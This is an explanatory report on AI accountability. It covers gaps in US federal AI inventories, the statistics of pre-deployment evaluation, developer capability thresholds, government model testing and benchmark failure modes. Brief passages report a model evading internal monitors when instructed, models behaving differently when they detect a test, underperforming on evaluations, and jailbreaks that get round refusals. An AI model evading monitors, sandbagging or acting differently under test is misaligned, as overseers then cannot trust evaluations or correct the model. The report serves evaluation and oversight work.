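On 12 December 2023 GAO published a review of the US federal AI inventories for fiscal year 2022, in which 20 of 23 major civilian agencies had reported 1,241 current and planned uses. The review found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories. Thirteen agencies had left out required information, such as a use's stage of development or a contact person. Nine had included a total of 277 research projects that the instructions told them to leave out, and four had listed duplicates. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

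Agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions, among other things. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the permitted answers fit. GAO reached its findings mainly by comparing the inventories with the instructions and testing the data for obvious errors. This can reveal blanks and misplaced entries, but it cannot show whether the five agencies with full entries had listed every use.

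*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) tracks the same uses across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases, which contained 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries. The number of questions also changed, from 10 to 62 and then to 36, so an answer could disappear because the government had stopped asking the question.

The releases had no identifiers that lasted from one year to the next. The 2024 file had none, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked one. Das and colleagues therefore first linked entries within the same agency if their titles were identical or one long title began with the other. They then scored the similarity of each remaining pair, weighting the title at 72%, the description at 20% and the office responsible at 8%. An algorithm proposed the best one-to-one pairs, and the first author reviewed those with high enough scores. For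 example, the author accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, but rejected a match between a climate change tool and an asset assessment tool.

The procedure linked 254 entries between 2023 and 2024, 1,332 between 2024 and 2025, and 227 between 2023 and 2025. It followed 150 uses through all three releases. About 800 entries from 2024 had no match in 2025. Agencies may have ended some of those uses and renamed, merged or split others, and a reader of the published files often cannot tell which happened.

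In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the matched uses as affecting people's rights or safety. The following year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the inventory, merged those labels into a single high-impact category. Of the 272, 228 entered the new category and 44, about one in six, did not. Agencies labelled 16 of the 44 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written justification. They labelled the other 28 "not high-impact", which requires none, and gave no reason for 18 of them. All 44 became exempt from reporting on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. Thirteen uses that had neither label in 2024 became high-impact.

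Some of the 44 may deserve their lower rating. The merger of the labels is a weak explanation, though, because Das and colleagues note that the new category covers the same kinds of effects as the old ones. The written justifications don't explain much either. All 32 of the Justice Department's "presumed" entries used the same sentence, which restated the official definition. The 2025 release lists PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, twice. The Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. The 44 include only uses the researchers could match, so the share among all uses might be higher or lower.

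Das and colleagues also compared individual answers to questions that the rules required agencies to answer in both 2024 and 2025. Across four such questions, one agency supplied 89% of the new answers, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. When asked whether a use needed and had a security authorisation, the Justice Department left every answer blank in 2024 but answered for every entry in 2025, accounting for 105 of the 110 new answers among matched uses. Veterans Affairs did the opposite and accounted for 84 of the 89 answers that disappeared. In the full inventories, the share of required answers given to that question hardly changed, from 46.2% to 46.0%, so a government-wide completion rate would have hidden both changes.

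These shifts probably reflect paperwork decisions in two departments more than changes to the systems. In 2024 Veterans Affairs described the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race, sex and age among the factors the score used. In 2025 it left those fields blank, although nothing in the record indicates that the system had changed.

Das and colleagues relied only on what agencies published, so they can show that an explanation is missing, but not whether officials had a good reason that they never wrote down. They also cannot count uses that agencies never reported. Some common tools are hard to trace even when agencies report them. In 2025, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in a separate file on commercial products, where they were not asked about the data or oversight involved in each use.

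### Comparing public registers across countries

An inventory can also look complete because it requires very little information. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records from national and transnational registers covering 72 countries. They mapped the registers' different questions onto 23 common fields and distinguished structural omissions, where a register has no question about a piece of information, from reporting omissions, where the question is left unanswered.

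The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but its average completion rate was 54.9%, the lowest in the comparison. Argentina and Singapore had completion rates of 100%, but their inventories had only five and eight fields. Ranking governments by completion rate would therefore favour those that request less information. Every inventory named the system and the organisation responsible, but only the US one had a field for how people could appeal. Only the Dutch and US inventories had fields for risks.

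Das and Guha also checked whether different registers for the same country listed the same systems. They generated 490 possible matches between national registers and two international collections, reviewed them by hand, and confirmed 81. Norway's national register had 179 records and an international collection had 65 for the country, with 48 appearing in both. For the Netherlands, only 9 records matched between lists of 1,507 and 168.

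The low overlap in these figures is good evidence that no single register should be treated as the full list, but it cannot show how many systems are missing. The capture-recapture formula would give about 242 systems for Norway, which is at least plausible, and about 28,000 for the Netherlands, which is not credible. The lists cover different dates and use different definitions, and Das and Guha warn that their method may have missed genuine matches. They conclude that registers are not censuses of government AI.

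### Whether inventories are worth the paperwork

These findings support the common objection that inventories turn into paperwork. The Department of Agriculture published its inventory as required, but most of the uses listed lacked a security authorisation. The Justice Department could meet its duty to justify 32 classifications by pasting in the same sentence each time. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the process should not be "a box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy". Detailed forms can worsen the problem, because staff who declare a high-impact system take on more work than those who don't report it or who choose a lower category.

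The other components of assurance cannot cover a model that nobody has listed. Even if a log records the model's activity, nobody will connect those records to an owner or an approved purpose. Even a weak inventory can expose other failures. Inspectors at the Department of Agriculture found the 73 missing authorisations by comparing the department's list of AI uses with its security records.

The objection is convincing against long forms that nobody uses, but much less so against the list itself. A bank could require a few fields for every use, such as an identifier, owner, purpose and version, and keep the longer questions for material uses. It could also give staff a practical reason to keep entries accurate by making the inventory part of daily work, for instance by refusing to pay an AI vendor's invoice unless it carries an inventory number. Neither the government reviews nor the academic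 studies measured whether this reduces harm to customers.

### Keeping a history of each entry

An organisation can avoid losing information from its inventory by adding a new version of an entry whenever something changes and keeping the old one. Das and colleagues recommend persistent public identifiers, links between entries that agencies have renamed, merged, split or moved, and a log of changes to the inventory's questions. Retired entries and revised answers would stay visible, with the dates when they applied. The researchers cite a study of two German register platforms that publish no obligation to update entries and keep no earlier versions, so readers cannot use them to find what an organisation reported last year.

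Each version needs one date for when the change happened and another for when somebody recorded it. For the translation tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, these would be June 2025 and July 2026. A reviewer could then see that the tool had run for about a year before the public inventory showed it as deployed. If an organisation publishes only the start date, the corrected entry looks as if it had always been right.

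Das and colleagues also want agencies to explain every move into or out of a high-risk category. The entry would give the old and new categories, the office responsible, the evidence it considered, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. If the bank lowered its complaints system from the high tier to the medium tier, a reviewer could check the reason "The bank cut the maximum claim from $500 to $50 on 3 March" against the system's settings, whereas "The system does not significantly affect customers" would only restate the new rating.

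A blank field also needs an explanation. In their analysis, Das and colleagues separated substantive answers from five other kinds of entry: an explicit "no", "not applicable", "unknown", "withheld" and blank. They recommend that public files distinguish a required answer that is missing from one that is pending, withheld by law or no longer required. Without this distinction, an agency could stop answering a difficult question and appear to have been excused from it.

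An annual review is too slow for systems that change every few weeks, so certain events should trigger an update to the inventory. For the complaints system, these would include a new model version from the vendor, a change to the prompt or the data, a new permission, a new use, a serious incident, or the departure of the named owner. The bank could also set a numerical trigger, such as a 50% rise in complaints. Software can detect several of these events. When the hash of the prompt changes, for example, it could open a draft of the updated entry and notify the owner to check whether the purpose and risk rating are still correct.

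Some changes will not set off a trigger, because a vendor may not announce an update and a manager may not mention a new use. The bank should therefore review every entry at fixed intervals, and more often for high-tier uses. It should also pick some entries at random and compare them with the running systems. For each outdated entry, the reviewer can count the days between the change and the entry's correction to measure how far the inventory lags behind the models.

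## What a pre-deployment evaluation establishes

The inventory entry for the bank's complaints system links to an evaluation of version 4.2, dated 2 October 2026. The result is evidence for a decision about that version in the use the bank tested, which was recommending compensation on claims under $500, with staff approving each payment. It would not support letting the system pay claims by itself.

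### From a claim to a decision

The evaluators start by writing down a claim that the test could refute, such as "Version 4.2 recommends compensation for at least 90% of the complaints that deserve it". They also have to choose who decides which complaints deserve compensation. Two experienced complaint handlers could judge each case without seeing the system's answer, and a third could resolve their disagreements.

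The bank then freezes the configuration: the vendor's model version, the prompt, the filter, the account data the system can reach, and settings such as how much randomness the model uses. A configuration mistake can spoil a whole set of results. Nineteen days after releasing its language model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The correction appears in the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public report on its testing.

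The choice of measure can decide the result of an evaluation. If only 5% of complaints deserve compensation, a system that never recommends any is right 95% of the time, so accuracy would be a poor measure. A better one is the share of deserving complaints that the system finds, with a separate limit on how often it recommends compensation for complaints that deserve none. Evaluators should set the thresholds based on the consequences of mistakes, or on how well staff do the job without the system.

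Evaluators should fix both measures and thresholds before they see any results. Suppose a new prompt makes no difference, and the bank compares it with the old one on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one measure shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a manager who picks the measure after seeing the results will often be able to report an improvement that is only luck.

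The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published a guide to best practice for automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide divides the work into designing a protocol, experimenting to bring out the model's full ability, writing the code, running it while tracking results, and debugging. The grader is often another language model, which can grade thousands of answers consistently but also makes mistakes. If it wrongly fails 3% of good answers and wrongly passes 3% of bad ones, a system that truly passes 99% of cases will appear to pass about 96%, so people should check a sample of the grades by hand.

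An accountable manager can then release the system, restrict it (as with the $500 limit on claims), delay it or reject it. A delay gives the team time to fix a fault. The team should then retest the system on new cases, because a system repaired using the failed cases will do better on them. The evaluators should also record how many versions they tried, because if twenty mediocre versions take the same test, one may pass by luck.

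Managers sometimes release a system that missed its threshold. This can be sensible, for example when a backlog of unanswered complaints might harm customers more than a system that finds 87% of the deserving ones. The bank should record the decision as an exception, with the threshold missed, the reason, who approved it, any extra limits, and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception can easily become the standard.

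### How much a pass rate can show

Suppose the evaluators collect 400 past complaints that deserved compensation, and version 4.2 recommends it for 376 of them, or 94%. A different 400 complaints would have given a slightly different figure. For a pass rate p from n independent cases, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here runs from 91.7% to 96.3%. If evaluators used this method on many tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The whole interval is above the bank's 90% threshold, so the evidence supports the claim. Had the bank tested only 100 complaints and passed 94, the interval would run from 89.3% to 98.7%, and the bank could not rule out a true rate below the threshold. It should say beforehand whether the score has to clear the threshold or the lower end of the interval does.

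The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and test writers often break this assumption by rewording the same case. Suppose the 400 complaints are really 40 complaints, each written in ten ways. If version 4.2 misunderstands one wording, it will probably misunderstand the others. With m cases in each group and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the effective number of cases is

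n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 400 cases provide only as much information as 400 / 5.5, or about 73, independent cases. The interval widens to 88.5–99.5%, so version 4.2 no longer clearly passes, although its score is still 94%.

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly creates a similar problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two figures can differ and need separate calculations, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. If the bank ran 40 complaints a hundred times each, it would measure performance on those 40 very precisely but learn little about next week's complaints. Keller and colleagues favour generalized linear mixed models, which can account both for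 differences between questions and for a model's inconsistency on the same question. NIST illustrates the method with results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks and reports that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Evaluators still have to specify the statistical model correctly.

The simple formula also breaks down when a system makes no errors at all. It then gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluators had proved perfection. A better method starts from the chance that a system with true error rate p makes no errors in n independent trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

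(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%. Lowering it to one in ten thousand would take 30,000 such trials, which is why testing alone can rarely establish that a very serious error is also very rare.

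### The rule of three in Utah's prescribing pilot

The rule applies to the stages of a medical pilot in Utah. In October 2026 the state added three AI pilots, covering initial acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The year-long acne pilot lets software from Nolla Health prescribe topical treatments (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

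Suppose that each patient receives one prescription, and that the physician finds no errors among the first 100. The upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%. If the physician still had found no errors after 500 patients, the bound would fall to about 0.6%. A single error among the 500 would raise it to about 0.95%. These figures are calculated from the pilot's design, not its results, and the physician may well find errors.

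The 3% bound applies when advance approval stops. If the true error rate were that high, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription, and a physician would discover the errors only afterwards. Regulators might reasonably accept that risk for an acne cream but would find it much harder to justify for a blood thinner.

Even a clean record could be weaker than it looks:

- The physician may overlook errors. If reviewers catch only 80% of them, no detected errors in 500 decisions is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.75%.
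- The patients differ. If only 10 of the 500 were allergic to a treatment on the list, a perfect record with those 10 would still leave an upper bound of 26% for patients like them. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is only an approximation and works poorly for such small numbers.)
- The software may change. If the company installed a new version after the 300th patient, only 200 decisions would be evidence about the version in use, and the bound would be 1.5%.

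Despite these weaknesses, the staged design has an advantage over a single test because the physician reviews real patients from the start and the state can stop the pilot before most patients arrive.

### Validation in banks

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and fellow American bank regulators also allow a bank to use a model before validating it if an urgent business need prevents earlier validation, although they generally expect validation to come first. In that case, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

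For example, if interest rates jumped, a mortgage default model that the bank built when rates were low might begin to fail. A replacement that nobody has fully validated could be safer than the old model. The bank might use the replacement only for small loans and have underwriters check its predictions. The agencies set no deadline for finishing the validation, so the bank should set one itself and treat the early use as an exception that expires.

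Validation under the guidance has three components. One is an assessment of conceptual soundness, which examines the model's design, assumptions, choice of data, construction and early tests. A reviewer might ask why the mortgage model assumes that house prices in different regions move independently. When the theory behind a model is hard to inspect, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models.

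Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the mortgage model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 7% did, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it. Before deployment, the bank can run this analysis only on old loans, for instance by fitting the model to loans made up to 2022 and testing it on those made in 2023. It also can't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

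Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The bank can plan this work before deployment but can't complete it, so a certificate of validation issued before launch covers at most part of what the agencies mean by validation.

The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to force changes. They say that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on how the bank organises its risk department. A separate department can still approve every model it reviews, but independence affects rigour because a reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has an incentive to overlook problems. The agencies also warn of conflicts between the groups that develop and validate models.

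A vendor's model needs validation too, even if the vendor withholds its code and data. The bank should try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and should evaluate any adjustments it makes for its own use. If the bank extends a model to a new purpose, the agencies recommend that it consider analyzing that purpose further and reviewing the existing controls.

### NIST's two drafts

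The agencies left generative AI out of SR 26-2, so the bank has to look elsewhere for advice on testing its complaints system. NIST published two relevant drafts in 2026, and both are voluntary.

The earlier draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which a language model or agent answers a fixed set of questions or tasks and software scores the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's steps for evaluators, which are, in order, to define objectives and select benchmarks, implement and run the tests, and analyse and report the results. An evaluator who chooses a popular benchmark before defining objectives may produce a high score that has nothing to do with compensation. NIST's AI testing centre, which wrote the draft, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly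 useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) includes research on how reliably AI agents behave. Reliability matters because an average can hide inconsistent behaviour. An agent that completes a task correctly 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row, if the runs are independent.

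*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, August 2026) deals with the wider problem of deciding what to measure. It introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The resulting assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, uses "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the complaints system, a Block might concern how well the system serves customers who write poor English. The bank could collect data on it by having staff handle test complaints with the system's help and surveying them afterwards. A benchmark of written complaints would not show whether staff approve every recommendation without reading it.

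The method covers statistical models and agents as well as language models. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), contrasts it with one-size-fits-all tests. However, if two banks each design their own assessment, their results may not be comparable. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

### Performance, capability, propensity and safeguards

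Evaluators need several kinds of test for a general-purpose language model because it can do many things its buyer never asked for, whereas a model that predicts loan defaults can only output a probability.

Performance tests measure how well a system does its intended job, such as finding complaints that deserve compensation.

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a protected computer, when skilled people try to get the most out of it. This effort is called elicitation, and it may include giving the model tools, time and many attempts, and working around its refusals. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote a poor prompt or stopped too early.

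Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding tool, Codex. A monitor raised roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to what the developers intended, for Astra as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of an improvement on those tasks, but weaker evidence about the absolute amount of bad behaviour, because the monitor may miss some of it and a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

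Safeguard tests measure whether protections such as refusals, filters and account checks stop people who want to misuse the system. Evaluators have to specify which protections were switched on. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, without the extra filters it uses in its products. The results therefore cover only one layer of protection, and the complete system should be harder to misuse. For its tests with a fixed set of prompts, OpenAI reported 95% confidence intervals. It took half of those prompts from an attacking program that it had not used to produce training data, which helps to show whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks as well as familiar ones.

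OpenAI built some of its tests from conversations that its existing models had handled badly. A failure rate on such a test is useful for comparing two models, but it greatly overstates how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

A good result in one kind of test cannot make up for a missing test of another kind. Suppose the bank's language model can write convincing fraudulent emails but never does so unprompted. A good result on a propensity test would offer little protection against a criminal who asks for such emails, so the bank also needs strong safeguards. Filters on users' requests would do little to stop an agent from deleting account records by mistake. For that, the bank needs propensity tests and limits on what the agent is permitted to do.

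### How developers make threshold decisions

Leading AI developers set capability thresholds in advance and tie them to protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model at this level can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks that exploit them against many well-defended targets, without a human directing each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach this level.

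OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards it determined that Astra might reach the Critical level. Without waiting for certainty, it added encryption, stricter access controls and monitoring that could alert staff to stop a task. It also introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use, restricted the model for an initial period, and paused work that did not comply with the new rules.

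OpenAI then released Astra to the public on 3 September 2026. The model had passed a "Critical" threshold, which triggered stronger safeguards but did not prevent its release. The decision to release it therefore depended less on the capability test than on the claim that the safeguards were adequate for such a capable model. Some of OpenAI's own evidence complicates that claim. The company found Astra more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, but also found that it could sometimes evade internal monitors, one of the protections the release relied on, when testers instructed it to.

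Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two forms of the same model. Anthropic judged that the model met its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in November, and invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

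Offering two forms is a sensible way to restrict a release, since a vaccine laboratory may need abilities that most users do not. The uncertainty about CB-2 is harder to handle. A developer that treats a threshold as crossed whenever it is unsure, as OpenAI did while developing Astra, may impose unnecessary restrictions, but if it treats the threshold as not crossed, the safety of the release depends partly on a judgement the developer considers uncertain.

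These judgements cannot rest on a pass rate alone, because nobody has a sample of catastrophes from which to calculate one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents the company's case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Many of the conclusions use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" instead of numbers, which makes them hard to verify, but the numbered claims let critics identify which one they dispute.

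Anthropic also reported updating two thresholds, one for novel biological and chemical weapons and one for the automation of AI research. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold that proved vague or badly placed. Readers then need the old and new wording and the date of the change to work out whether a model would have passed under the old rule.

Developers also save work by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The comparison is reasonable if the earlier assessment was right, but any mistake in that assessment carries over. Small changes can also add up. If a developer accepts each new model as long as it is no more than 2% riskier than the last, the tenth successor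 could be 22% riskier than the original. An occasional full assessment would catch this. According to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for the 5.2 models again presents alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment, although it also includes a capabilities report by METR, an outside evaluator.

### Government testing in late 2026

In all these cases the developer wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and made the decision. The American and British governments also test some models before release, but as of early December 2026 neither country has a general law requiring developers to submit to this testing.

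The American scheme comes from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

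Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had completed the voluntary framework. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in early November the administration declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

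Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, since a public list of hacking tasks could help attackers and developers who want to train for the test. But secrecy leaves everyone else with little to rely on. The bank could not use a favourable government result as assurance without knowing the criteria, and a test of hacking ability would not show whether the model treats complaints correctly anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work and do not depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors. This would add a second opinion while preserving secrecy, but it would take more time and resources.

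The government's civilian testing body has also become less open. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which wrote AI 800-2, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political influence over the centre's findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more prominence and money.

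Testing in the United States is officially voluntary, but the government has put considerable pressure on developers. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model before release at the government's request. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. Both companies protested that the measures were excessive. In July the White House was considering an independent AI regulator modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a regulator might at least make these interventions more predictable.

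*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations since it was established in November 2023. The paper adds that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on the goodwill of the leading developers.

That weakness became apparent in September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). American developers can therefore share new models with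 the institute again, but they do not have to. The institute is not asking for compulsory rules. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 12 October, says that the institute wants to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

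## Why a passed test may not predict behaviour in use

In its evaluation, the bank's complaints system found 94% of the complaints that deserved compensation. The bank would like to conclude that the system will do about as well with next month's customers. That conclusion depends on five premises besides the score:

1. The test measures the property in the claim.
2. The model showed its full ability during the test.
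3. The model behaved as it would have outside a test.
4. The bank deployed the version that it tested.
5. Real use resembles the test.

Adding more test cases would narrow the confidence interval, but it wouldn't make any of these premises true. The harm from a false premise depends on the claim it supports. If a model performs below its ability in a test of sorting complaints, the bank only underrates a useful tool, but if it does so in a test of hacking ability, its developer may release it with weak safeguards.

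### Whether the test measures the claim

CatchBench is a benchmark for software that audits AI agents. Part of it scores tools that look for over-privilege, where an agent has more permissions than its task needs. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues worked through one such tool's result in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The tool, a scanner that combines five rules, had an F1 score of 0.654 across 1,187 agent configurations.

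F1 combines precision, the share of flagged permissions that really are excessive, with recall, the share of excessive permissions that the tool flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rule that flags every permission has perfect recall, and its precision is the share p of permissions that are excessive, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). On CatchBench this rule scores 0.601, which implies that about 43% of the permissions are excessive. The scanner scores 0.654, only 0.053 higher than flagging everything.

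The configurations come from six sources, and the scanner's results differ greatly between them:

| Source | How the benchmark's makers decided what was excessive | Scanner | Flag everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Language models judged | 0.448 | 0.388 | +0.060 |
| n8n | Language models judged | 0.411 | 0.154 | +0.257 |
| mcp | Language models judged | 0.644 | 0.654 | −0.010 |
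| injecagent | Relabelled an existing list of tools | 0.961 | 0.750 | +0.211 |
| sweagent | Counted permissions unused in one run | 0.570 | 0.574 | −0.004 |
| synthetic | Added excessive permissions on purpose | 0.842 | 0.763 | +0.079 |

The scanner scores lowest on n8n, at 0.411, but this is its largest improvement over flagging everything, because few permissions in that source are excessive. Its score on mcp is higher, at 0.644, but slightly worse than flagging everything. A buyer could not learn this from the pooled score alone.

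The scanner scored best on the injecagent configurations, where the permission that the task needs always comes first. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule based only on this order, ignoring what the permissions do, finds all 510 excessive permissions with no false alarms. A high score on these configurations is therefore weak evidence that a tool can distinguish needed permissions from excessive ones by what they do. The sweagent labels are also doubtful, because an agent may need a permission that it happened not to use in one run.

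Using language models as judges can also produce circular results. CatchBench labels some permissions as excessive only when two models agree, so either model would have perfect recall if tested on those labels. To avoid this, Zhao, Li and colleagues tested a third model, which scored 0.695 against the scanner's 0.648 on the configurations both had judged.

Pooled scores can also hide differences between systems. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examines tools that diagnose faults in software made up of many small services. When one tool's overall lead over another was smaller than the variation in that lead between systems, the other tool usually scored higher on some systems. Question format may matter too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that developers who rely on multiple-choice questions will misjudge risks such as models helping with chemical weapons, but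 the prediction is based on tests of other properties.

The best remedy is to report results separately for each source or group, next to the score of a trivial rule, and to explain where the right answers came from. The bank's 94% might mean that the system found 352 of 360 deserving complaints in fluent English (98%) but only 24 of 40 in poor English (60%).

### Leaked test questions

A test also stops measuring ability if the model was trained on the answers. Suppose 160 of the bank's 400 test complaints leaked into the training data, and the model reproduces the right answer to each. If it gets 85% of unfamiliar complaints right, it will score 364 out of 400, or 91%, and pass the bank's 90% threshold.

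Developers sometimes train on test questions without realising it or reporting it correctly. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had said the company trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, when it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The corrected card replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not seen, which was possible only because someone had held those puzzles back.

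*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied how often benchmarks take such precautions. Its project, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 countermeasures. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, and a benchmark earns points for lowering either. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. A benchmark that restricts such runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

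BenchRisk converts these points to scores out of 100. Of the 26 benchmarks, 24 scored 28 or less for longevity, meaning whether a benchmark stays reliable over time, and six of those scored zero. The public and private versions of ARC-AGI had the same scores for consistency and comprehensiveness, but the private version scored 52 for longevity and the public version scored 9. The private version was the basis for competitions, whose organisers have to keep the test hidden from entrants.

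BenchRisk's scores measure precautions against leaks rather than actual leaks, and they depend on judgement. Five reviewers who separately scored one benchmark agreed only moderately. AILuminate, which has the highest scores overall, shares an author with BenchRisk. Still, the main finding is hard to dispute, because most academic benchmarks publish their questions so that other researchers can repeat the work.

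If the test is secret, outsiders can't check it for wrong answers. The bank could publish its method and a few sample complaints, keep the scored complaints private, and replace those once it has used them to change the system.

### Ability that a test fails to bring out

A model may fail a task only because it ran out of time or lacked a tool. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one test configuration unless it describes how the testers drew out those capabilities.

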